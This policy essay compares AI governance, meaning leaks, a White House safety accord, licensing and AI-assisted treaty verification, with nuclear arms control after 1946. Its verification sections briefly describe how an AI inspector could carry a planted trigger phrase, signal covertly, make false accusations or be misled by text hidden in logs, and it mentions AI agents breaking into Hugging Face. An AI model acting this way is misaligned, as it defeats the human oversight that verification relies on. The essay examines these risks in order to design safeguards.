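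Chips also limit how widely a stolen model can be used. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One copy writing 50 tokens a second nonstop would cost up to about $22 a day, which even a small criminal group could afford. A million copies would cost up to about $22 million a day and need a vast number of chips. Stolen weights could therefore make a single attack possible long before they let a country run AI throughout its army and economy, and a thief planning one such attack may not care that the model is getting old.

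### What leaks do to a security regime

A leak can shorten the lead without the leader knowing. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, so forecasts made in the 1940s could not account for what he had given away. A leader whose weights have been stolen may likewise plan around a seven-month lead it no longer has.

Stolen models also create a gap in compute accounting, because inspectors who look for large training runs will not find one if the cheater copied a model that somebody else trained. Distillation has a similar but smaller effect, since it can reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability. This is another reason for an agreement to cover the chips that run models, though inspectors would still miss a few copies running on a small number of chips.

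A treaty between governments cannot bind everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. Nuclear inspectors could concentrate on states partly because hardly anyone else could build a reactor or a separation plant.

Easy copying also greatly helps a leader that wants to protect others. Even if a defense against the atomic bomb had existed in 1946, the United States would have had to build more equipment for each country it wanted to protect. A software fix costs almost nothing to copy. Anthropic reports that the makers of Firefox, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security flaws in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Everyone who installs the new version, including people in China, gets those fixes.

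If the leader shares only software patches, it keeps control of the model, but others have to wait for it to fix their software. It could instead let them use the model over the internet, but a rival would have to show its code to the leader and could lose access at any time, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Sharing the weights would let a rival defend itself without trusting the leader, but the rival could also use them to attack, and the leader could never take them back.

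## Who holds the lead: private companies and state weapons programs

If the American government wanted to offer China software patches, access to a model, or the model's weights, it would first have to get them from a company. In 1946, by contrast, Truman's government owned the bombs and the plants that made material for them, and it controlled the information needed to build more.

### The state monopoly of 1946

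Private contractors did much of the Manhattan Project's work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Other companies ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. But the government owned the plants and everything they made. When DuPont left Hanford in 1946, General Electric took over and the reactors kept making plutonium for the government.

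The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed seven weeks after Baruch's speech, turned this wartime arrangement into a permanent monopoly. The new Atomic Energy Commission owned all the fissile material in the country and nearly all the plants that could produce it. The Act also created a class of secrets called restricted data, which covered almost everything about making bombs and fissile material, including ideas that private scientists had on their own. Anyone who shared this data intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

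Section 8 of the Act allowed for an agreement like the one Baruch proposed. Any part of the Act that conflicted with a treaty approved by the Senate, or with another international agreement approved by Congress, would lapse. The United States could therefore have handed its whole program to Baruch's Authority without buying out an owner or fighting a company in court.

The same law made smaller deals harder. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed in 1944 to keep working together on atomic energy after the war, but the Act cut Britain off. Its sponsor, Senator McMahon, later said there would have been no such law if he had known about the wartime agreements. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958.

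### What Washington can require of AI companies

Several competing companies hold the American lead in AI. Investors and lenders pay for their chips, and the public buys their products. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

No federal law clearly lets the government stop a company from training a model. The June export order that made Anthropic withdraw two models did not stop the company from using them internally or training better ones.

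The US government has mostly asked companies to cooperate instead. In an executive order on 2 June, President Trump told agencies to work "collaboratively with the private sector", according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). A voluntary framework for government review of leading models followed, but the White House kept it confidential. In September, a group of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to publish it. Confidential reviews may help American officials understand a model, but the Chinese government cannot rely on them.

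### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

The document is one page long. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* sets out its four requests. Each company should:

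- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, with attention to cybersecurity, biology and chemical threats, so that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- have an internal team to check that these controls work
- bring in an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them independently
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports

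The four points include no limit on the size of training runs and no request to slow down. The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, though he thought such codes could not simply be ignored. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

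The accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed to the ones that Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A federal task force led by the director of national intelligence oversees all this, and in October it told the companies to report incidents in which their systems go out of control (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

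The accord is a weak basis for a bargain with another country. American negotiators could tell China that six companies had hired auditors, but they could not promise that the companies would keep them, or that the auditors would find anything the companies wanted to hide. They could promise even less about Microsoft and Amazon, whose leaders attended the lunch but did not sign. Eight days earlier, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada but not the United States or China, had called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models.

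### Why companies find it hard to hold back

Many people inside the companies would like a way to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,171 later. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

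The letter argues that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. It does not ask for a pause now. Senior people signed it while their companies kept training bigger models, which suggests the pressure is as strong as the letter describes.

An agreement among the companies could relieve that pressure, but a joint promise to delay new products could violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Good intentions would be a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can reduce the legal risk by sponsoring voluntary agreements among companies for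 national defense and giving the participants a defense against antitrust suits.

Companies also have a lot of money at stake. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) and Tom's Hardware. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, less than 1% of one year's American output at the time. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is more than 2% of American output, though part of it goes abroad or has nothing to do with AI.

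This spending gives a rough idea of what restraint might cost. Suppose all $740 billion buys equipment that loses value evenly over five years, at about $12 billion a month. If a six-month pause left half of it idle, the owners would lose about $37 billion, or 5% of what they spent. The real loss of equipment value would probably be smaller, because buildings last longer than chips and a company that cannot train a new model can still use its chips to serve customers.

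Investors may lose much more if they have paid for growth that a pause would delay. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, reports that a leaked filing showed Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025. A company with such losses needs people to keep believing in its next model. By late October, five large companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to Bloomberg, including leases of up to 30 years. A lasting limit on compute would leave some of them paying rent on data centers they could not fill.

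Foreign customers would also object to any agreement that could cut off their access to AI models. Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June did this to all users, including those in allied countries. In 1946, the Soviet Union could argue about what the United States should do with its bombs, but no hospital or bank abroad depended on them.

### Whose rules and whose secrets

Companies also help write the rules that will apply to them. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (2026), citing Semafor and Politico, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the accord and circulated a draft before the lunch. The idea grew out of a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Some lobbying favors stricter rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive,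 Dario Amodei, promises substantial money to support a law requiring tests of leading models. Still, a foreign government may wonder whether an American promise would survive the next round of lobbying.

Trade secrets limit what the government can show others. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that trade secrets can be property. A pesticide maker had given data to the Environmental Protection Agency under a promise of confidentiality, and the Court held that the government might have to pay for disclosing it. But the company had no such claim for data it submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. The ruling suggests that Congress should settle what foreign inspectors may see before companies hand over their data.

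In 1946 the US government decided for itself which atomic secrets to reveal, and it published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report although it knew disclosure could help a rival. An AI company that revealed a training method would lose its advantage over American competitors as well as Chinese ones, so it has more reason to refuse than the government did.

### Witnesses outside the government

Private ownership also has advantages for a security regime. Rivals can use the companies' products, so they need not rely entirely on what officials tell them. Employees speak in public and sometimes give evidence against their employers. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging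 Face. An Atomic Energy Commission employee who described a comparable problem to a newspaper could have gone to prison.

Ordinary business law can also make companies disclose information. Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering warned that its systems might expose it to "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in could force the company to produce internal documents. Companies are also used to outside accountants, insurers and safety inspectors, so an AI auditor would be less of a novelty to them than a foreign inspector was to the managers of a Soviet uranium plant.

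Some companies have gone further and let evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had given six METR staff access much like its own employees have. The company compares these evaluators to bank examiners who work permanently at the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

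These evaluators see far more than an outsider who tests a finished product, but redactions can hide much of this information from others, as they did with METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration. Bank examiners have legal authority to inspect, whereas these evaluators would have to leave if Anthropic or OpenAI ended the arrangement.

American evaluators' work is more useful as a precedent for international inspection than as reassurance to Beijing, which may not trust it. A company that has already given outside evaluators desks, passwords and a way to publish has solved some of the practical problems that an international inspector would face.

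### The party and the companies in China

Private companies also lead China's AI industry, but the Communist Party has more ways to control them. It has committees inside many large companies. State bodies have bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a seat on the subsidiary's board. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, and no court was likely to overrule them.

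China also had binding rules on AI products well before the American accord. Since August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Like the American export order, these rules focus on who can use a model. They exempt research and development not offered to the public, so a laboratory can train a powerful model for internal use without either step.

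The party could probably stop such a training run more easily than Washington could, but that doesn't mean it already directs the companies' research. The companies compete hard with one another, and local governments support their own favorites. Party leaders also want economic growth and a strong rival to American AI, which gives them reasons not to intervene. Mahmood notes that China's top spy chief has warned that AI threatens the party's rule. That would give the party a strong motive to control AI, though not necessarily to reach an agreement with the United States.

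In negotiations, the Chinese government can promise that its companies will obey an agreement, but few independent witnesses could tell outsiders whether they did. The US government has very little power to make that promise, though many independent witnesses could report on what American companies do.

### A government project

One solution is for the government to run the leading AI program itself. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work. The commission mainly wanted the United States to win the race, but a state program could also help control the technology. A single owner could stop a training run without asking competitors to stop too. Taxes could replace money from investors, who expect a return.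 The government could impose the clearances and isolated buildings that RAND thinks are necessary for the best protection of AI secrets. It could also offer the entire program in a treaty, as Truman could have done.

Taking over the existing companies would be difficult. Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the owners of leading AI companies would want a high price. A contractor system like DuPont's would avoid some of this, but the companies would have to accept the government as owner of their best models. DuPont gave up the atomic business because it had little interest in staying, whereas OpenAI and Google want to stay in AI.

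A state program would also lose much of what makes AI easier to monitor than the bomb. Secrecy laws would silence employees, public products would fall behind the secret ones, and any evaluators would work for the government. Beijing would have reason to see the program as military and speed up its own. There is also a danger at home. Amodei warns that AI could let a government gain enormous power and avoid democratic oversight, for example through an automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders.

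The atomic case gives only limited support for public ownership. In 1946 the United States government owned everything it needed to make a deal, and it still preferred to keep its program. State ownership meant no private owners could block an agreement, but it also gave generals and officials a program of their own to defend.

### Licensing private companies

Amodei proposes leaving AI in private hands and regulating it much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. An approved third party would test each model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model's deployment if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to protect their weights and report serious incidents promptly. If AI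 later came to resemble nuclear material usable in a weapon, Amodei would consider stronger measures.

Aircraft are an imperfect comparison because an airliner can do little harm before it flies, but an AI model can help with research or break into other computers while its developer is still testing it. Power over deployment alone would therefore not cover some of the most important uses. Amodei's November plan would also include power to block risky training and a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

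Nuclear energy is a more useful precedent for what licensing can achieve internationally. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under license. In 1977 the United States signed an agreement that opened its civilian nuclear plants to IAEA inspection, and US regulations require private licensees to admit the inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also provides for international inspections of privately owned chemical plants. So a government can promise inspection of a plant it doesn't own, as long as its law requires the owner to cooperate.

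For an agreement that limits training or admits inspectors, licensing would give Washington most of what it needs and keep the outside witnesses. The case for public ownership is stronger if the agreement requires the leader to hand over its models or shut down its whole program, because a license doesn't entitle the government to give away a company's property. Public ownership might also become necessary if companies could not protect their model weights under any license.

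Neither solution is close. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse, with Johnson saying the House's earlier AI report has been "rendered obsolete" by the technology. Congress received the first atomic energy bill in October 1945, when the country had just seen what the bomb could do, and still took ten months to pass the Atomic Energy Act. If a licensing law took as long, a rival seven months behind would match the models that prompted the law before it passed.

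## Inspection that reveals less: AI as a verification tool

Even if a law requires a company to admit foreign inspectors, they will remember what they see. To confirm that a data center ran only the work its owner declared, an inspector would have to study the code, the chips and the network, and would leave knowing a good deal about how the company trains its models. Governments have the same worry about their military sites. AI might help, because software can examine secret information, report one agreed fact and then have its memory erased.

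### The Soviet case against inspection

Gromyko set out the Soviet objection in the Security Council in March 1947. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947), he said that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs. He expected that most of the control body would not wish the Soviet Union well, and he refused to let that majority decide the fate of the Soviet economy. He wanted strict rules to limit inspectors' access to equipment and operations.

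The Soviet Union feared showing American bombers their targets. It also objected to giving a hostile majority the power to refuse it a license for a reactor.

The Wilson Center recounts that in October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist with the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov and Beria that their position was weak because they seemed to oppose verification altogether. Four weeks later, Stalin approved Molotov's proposal for inspection bodies.

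### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that most states face the Soviet problem. Arming is expensive, and two rivals would often be better off with a deal to limit it. Fear of cheating only partly explains why they fail to agree. A state could prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect everything, but this would also show the rival how to win a war.

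A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, and it must not teach the monitoring side so much that attacking or arming becomes more attractive than keeping the deal. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, Coe and Vaynman's condition for deterring secret cheating is:

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value that the deal creates for the two sides together, which is the most a cheater can lose. G is what the cheater would gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of the effort.

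Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, k is 1 and G is 40. Monitoring has to catch at least 22% of attempts. If the weapon is twice as valuable, so that G is 80, monitoring has to catch 67%. Suppose also that any monitoring good enough to catch more than half of attempts would expose too many military secrets. The two sides can then make a deal about the ordinary weapon (G = 40) but not about the decisive one (G = 80). If monitoring exposed no other secrets, they could always make a deal by agreeing to more monitoring, however tempting the weapon was.

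Coe and Vaynman test this on Iraq, the interwar period, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

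Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections that would have revealed how little war material it had. The head of its navy ministry called this the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

The theory fits these cases well, but it depends on how dangerous each government thinks an inspection would be, and governments can change their minds. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. They then accepted inspections under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles.

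### Three inspections or seven

In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, the objection became a dispute over how many inspections to allow. Instruments outside a country could detect nuclear tests in the air, under water or in space, but they could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the United States maintained that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests of less than five kilotons. It therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

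Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, compared with the 20 the United States suggested. The Soviets withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev (1962) wrote the following September that each side's own instruments were adequate for detecting even underground tests, but by December he had again accepted inspection in principle.

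Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, said the United States had lowered the number of inspections it sought from between 12 and 20 a year to between eight and ten. He offered to accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on the way to a site. He admitted that a suspicious tremor near a sensitive defense installation would be a real problem. Khrushchev replied that he still thought inspections unnecessary and would allow two or three a year only for the sake of agreement.

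The United States lowered its demand to seven inspections a year in February 1963. In April it reportedly suggested 30 inspections over seven years, a little more than four a year, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three a year, according to the Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note*. The treaty signed three weeks later banned tests everywhere except underground and required no inspections.

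The figures of three and seven inspections were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Neither came from a technical expert, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out. Even Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

The quality of the analysis mattered as well, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the instruments left 50 unexplained tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. Three random inspections, the Soviet number, would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven, the American number, would have a 14% chance. If better analysis explained 40 of the other tremors, three inspections would have a 30% chance, more than twice the chance of seven without it. AI could help in the same way, by making a few inspections as useful as many.

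### Checking a weapon without seeing it

Inspectors under the INF Treaty could also easily confuse the banned SS-20 missile with the permitted SS-25 because the two had an identical first stage, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains. American officials first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but then realized that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either, and settled on monitoring one missile factory. According to Coe and Vaynman, a sensor at the exit would show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors stayed outside the Russian factory for two decades and x-rayed containers large enough to hold a banned missile.

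Inspecting nuclear warheads requires a stricter version of this, called an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from a closed container. The full measurement could reveal how the warhead works, so it goes only to a computer in a sealed box. The computer checks a few agreed points, such as whether the container holds weapon-grade plutonium and whether the amount exceeds a set minimum, and shows only a green or red light as the result.

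Both sides have to trust the box. The warhead's owner fears that it secretly stores the measurement, and the inspector fears that it always shows green. Engineers therefore build it from simple parts that both sides can examine. They can also build several identical boxes, let the inspector choose one at random for the test, and let both sides take the others apart. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on such a system from 1996, and Britain and Norway later built one together, but no treaty has used one for routine warhead checks.

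### Watching from outside

AI can improve the analysis of information that a country already has about its rival. For example, it can use satellite images, electricity data, customs records and job advertisements to produce a ranked list of suspicious sites. The monitoring country has to trust only its own software, and the rival does not have to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the first strategic arms limitation agreement possible, after similar talks had failed in 1964.

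Governments can use satellite images now, but the images show more about buildings than about computing. Baker and colleagues treat them as a weaker supplement to their six layers of verification.

Outside analysis is most useful for finding undeclared sites. The IAEA already relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find them, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Better analysis could improve those tips.

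### An inspector that forgets

An AI inspector could read the code, the logs and perhaps the model itself on a sealed computer inside the data center. It would give one of a few agreed answers, and then both sides would wipe or destroy the computer's memory, erasing everything the inspector had read. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* gives the example of a cloud company that says it does not train AI on its customers' data. A purpose-built machine could read the training data and report only whether the claim was true.

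*Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) places such tools in a wider scheme of structured transparency. Besides AI analysis, the scheme includes blacking out sensitive details, refusing certain questions and limiting how often anyone may ask. These limits are necessary even if each answer is very short, because 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from a million. A single yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so it could not give away a two-terabyte model, which contains 16 trillion bits.

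The inspected side must trust that only the answer leaves and that the inspector's memory is really erased. The other side must trust the inspector's judgment and the material the inspected side gives it. AI models can already read code and logs well enough to make the idea plausible, but no two rival governments have agreed to use such an inspector. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that it would require favorable developments in AI. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the problem of trusting them remains.

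### Proofs of what the chips did

Cryptography can sometimes replace the inspector's judgment. In a zero-knowledge proof, one side convinces the other that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could publish a hash of its model's weights and later prove that a particular answer came from those weights, while keeping them secret. It would use the private data and a record of the computation to generate the proof, a short file that anyone can check. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new verification tools could make AI rules credible without exposing states' or companies' secrets.

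The two sides do not have to trust each other, but they do have to trust the mathematics and the device that recorded the computation. If that device is the chip itself, China would have to trust an American design or the United States would have to trust a Chinese one. Nvidia's chips already have secure areas that can run only approved code, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that these would withstand an attack by a determined state.

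Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system that data centers could add to their existing equipment. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a discussion of the draft, notes that both sides would still need chip tracking they trust, because the system does not cover hidden data centers.

The simplest proofs are the most mature. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods and would also be useful to businesses. Checking everything a large data center does is much further off. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the technical demonstrations as in their infancy and short of talent and funding.

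### More watching than people could do

In 1946 Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought one uranium plant would need about 300 inspectors. At the same rate, 50 large data centers would need 15,000, all with skills that AI companies pay very well for. Copies of an AI system could instead watch every site continuously, taking in logs, camera images and network records and sending out alerts.

An AI verification system has to be extremely accurate. If a data center runs a million jobs a day, one mistake in 100,000 would produce ten a day, and each could start an argument between two governments. The inspected side would also have to trust that nobody had secretly changed the system to look for something else. Companies can already use AI to sort through logs, but no system is yet reliable enough for a treaty.

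### A declared training run, step by step

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and a company declares a run on 25,000 chips for 90 days, which comes to about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilization. The other government wants to know whether the company is using some of those chips for a second, undeclared run.

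Before the run starts, the company files hashes of its code and training data, so it cannot change the code or data later without detection. During the run, it saves a copy of the unfinished model every hour and files a hash of each copy. This divides the run into 2,160 segments.

The two governments have jointly built an inspector, consisting of an AI model and a cluster of 1,000 chips in a sealed room at the data center. The inspector picks segments at random, repeats the computation from the saved copy at the start of each one, and checks that the result matches the saved copy at the end. A hidden run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 13% of the chip-hours, so the company would have to fake about 278 segments. Repeating 36 random segments gives a 99% chance of finding at least one fake. The inspector's cluster takes 25 hours to repeat a segment, so all 36 take less than 38 days.

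Daley warns that detecting a violation after the company has trained and copied a model gives the other side information but no warning. An inspector that spread its checks evenly would have an 81% chance of finding a fake within the first 30 days if the company cheated throughout the run.

So far the inspector needs only ordinary programs. The AI model is useful for questions that no formula can answer. It can judge whether a failed match came from a broken chip or a false record, whether the code does what its description claims, and whether the company ran its chips inefficiently to hide spare capacity. A human expert could make these judgments too, but would learn the company's training methods in the process.

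At the end of the inspection, the inspector gives one of three answers: consistent with the declaration, inconsistent, or unable to tell. Then the two governments wipe the cluster. If the answer is "inconsistent", people have to visit, and the company has to reveal more.

This covers only one declared data center, and it assumes that a fake segment always fails the check. The same large computation can give slightly different results each time it runs, so the inspector has to accept small differences without letting fakes pass.

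### Who builds the inspector

An information barrier for warheads can be built from a few simple circuits that engineers examine one by one, but nobody can read an AI model's weights to confirm how it will behave. Whoever trained the model could have taught it to answer "consistent" whenever a certain phrase appeared in the logs. Building the model jointly helps, but each side would still have to check a vast amount of training data for examples the other had planted.

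One solution is to divide the work according to what each side most needs. The monitoring side mainly needs an honest judgment, so it could supply the AI model. The inspected side mainly needs to prevent leaks, so it could supply the room and control what leaves it. If the model could send out only one of three words, the inspected side would not have to understand the model.

The leader would have good reason to refuse this arrangement. To inspect a Chinese data center with its best model, the United States would have to put that model's weights in a building that China controls, where Chinese engineers might steal them. It would probably send a weaker model instead.

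The follower may also trust the leader's best model least. A very capable model might signal covertly through the timing of its answers or the power it uses, and experts with weaker models might not notice. The leader could also train it to make false accusations that would justify new sanctions. The inspected side would want to appeal by rerunning the check, but that would require the two governments to keep the evidence they had promised to erase.

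An open-weight model may be the best compromise. Both sides could download the same copy, study it for as long as they liked and test it on their own data centers first. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the leading closed one, a small drawback for this job. But a side that wanted to cheat could also practice against the model, for example by hiding text in the logs that misleads it. Both sides would still have to worry about who trained it, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

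Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar arrangement with human inspectors from a third party. It works only if each side believes that the third party is impartial and that the other side has not penetrated it. With an AI inspector, both sides must instead trust the model, the room and the people who maintain them.

### When better analysis makes agreement harder

Daley argues that progress on one of these problems can make another worse. An AI that can find a forbidden training run in the data can extract other information from it too. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's supply of chips is. Combined with satellite pictures, hiring and publications, the reports might reveal the schedule for new models. The rival can also store them and study them later with better AI.

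A government that fears being spied on will provide less data. The other side will then be less certain that the government is complying, and the other side's domestic critics will demand more access, which makes the fear of spying worse. A better monitor can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring system so that the inspected side can check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers the approach unproven for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

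The history gives Daley's argument mixed support. Better satellites made arms agreements easier in the 1970s, and a narrower inspection plan helped produce the INF Treaty. A country can also analyze satellite pictures and job advertisements without any agreement, so only the extra secrets that treaty data would reveal count against signing one. But Cold War analysts could not combine thousands of small clues as easily as AI can. A government deciding whether to share its data also has to guess how good its rival's AI will be in ten years.

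Daley also notes that both sides gain from warning each other only if neither expects a temporary lead to become permanent. A leader that expects a lasting and decisive advantage has little reason to let anyone monitor its progress, however discreet the inspector is.

### Definitions and tolerable doubt

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that politics has limited nuclear verification more than technology has. Panda and James McKeon, who both worked on nuclear weapons policy, think people in AI often confuse two kinds of checking. The IAEA checks whether a country's civilian nuclear program is really civilian. Arms control treaties let countries check each other's compliance with agreed limits, and each treaty needs its own method.

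Panda calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". A company might train a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, pause for a week and then use another 6 × 10²⁴ to improve it. Under a threshold of 10²⁵, the company would have to declare this work if it counts as one run, but not if it counts as two. A better inspector could describe exactly what happened, but whether the company broke the rules would still depend on how the agreement defines a run.

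Panda also argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking, although he recognizes that governments find this hard when a technology could do enormous damage. If the chance of detecting a hidden run is 99%, one official may think that enough to deter cheating, while another refuses to risk the country's security on the remaining 1%. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity, which was possible but difficult.

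Panda and Daley both want technical work to begin before governments are ready to negotiate. Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Because AI leads are measured in months, Daley wants much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises.

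### Secrets that no filter can protect

AI inspection can help most when the fact the inspector needs is separate from the secret. For example, a company's training method is separate from the size of its training run, so a well-designed inspector could confirm the size without revealing the method.

Sometimes the fact being verified is itself the secret. Britain could not have let France count its war stocks without revealing how low they were. In 1946, an inspector needed to know the location of a Soviet uranium plant, which was also what an American bomber crew needed to attack it. An inspector with no memory could have kept the plant's methods secret, but someone would still have had to tell it where to go.

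The location of a large data center is usually less secret than that of a Soviet uranium plant in 1946, because satellites can photograph the building and journalists write about it. An AI inspector could therefore do more to answer the objection that inspection reveals secrets for a commercial data center than it could have for the Soviet plant. Secret military data centers are closer to the 1946 case.

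Gromyko's complaint about a hostile majority would remain. Even if both sides accepted the inspector's answer, people would still have to decide what to do when the answer was "inconsistent". A follower that expected to lose every vote on that question would have little reason to let the inspector in.

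## Defensive AI services and the security dilemma

A government that doubts its rivals' promises can still risk an agreement if it can defend itself against cheating. Defensive AI services might give it that ability. But many steps that protect one state endanger another, so defenses can also lead a rival to refuse an agreement.

### Jervis's two questions

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, explains when two states that only want to keep what they have can avoid threatening each other. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid any country with a coast.

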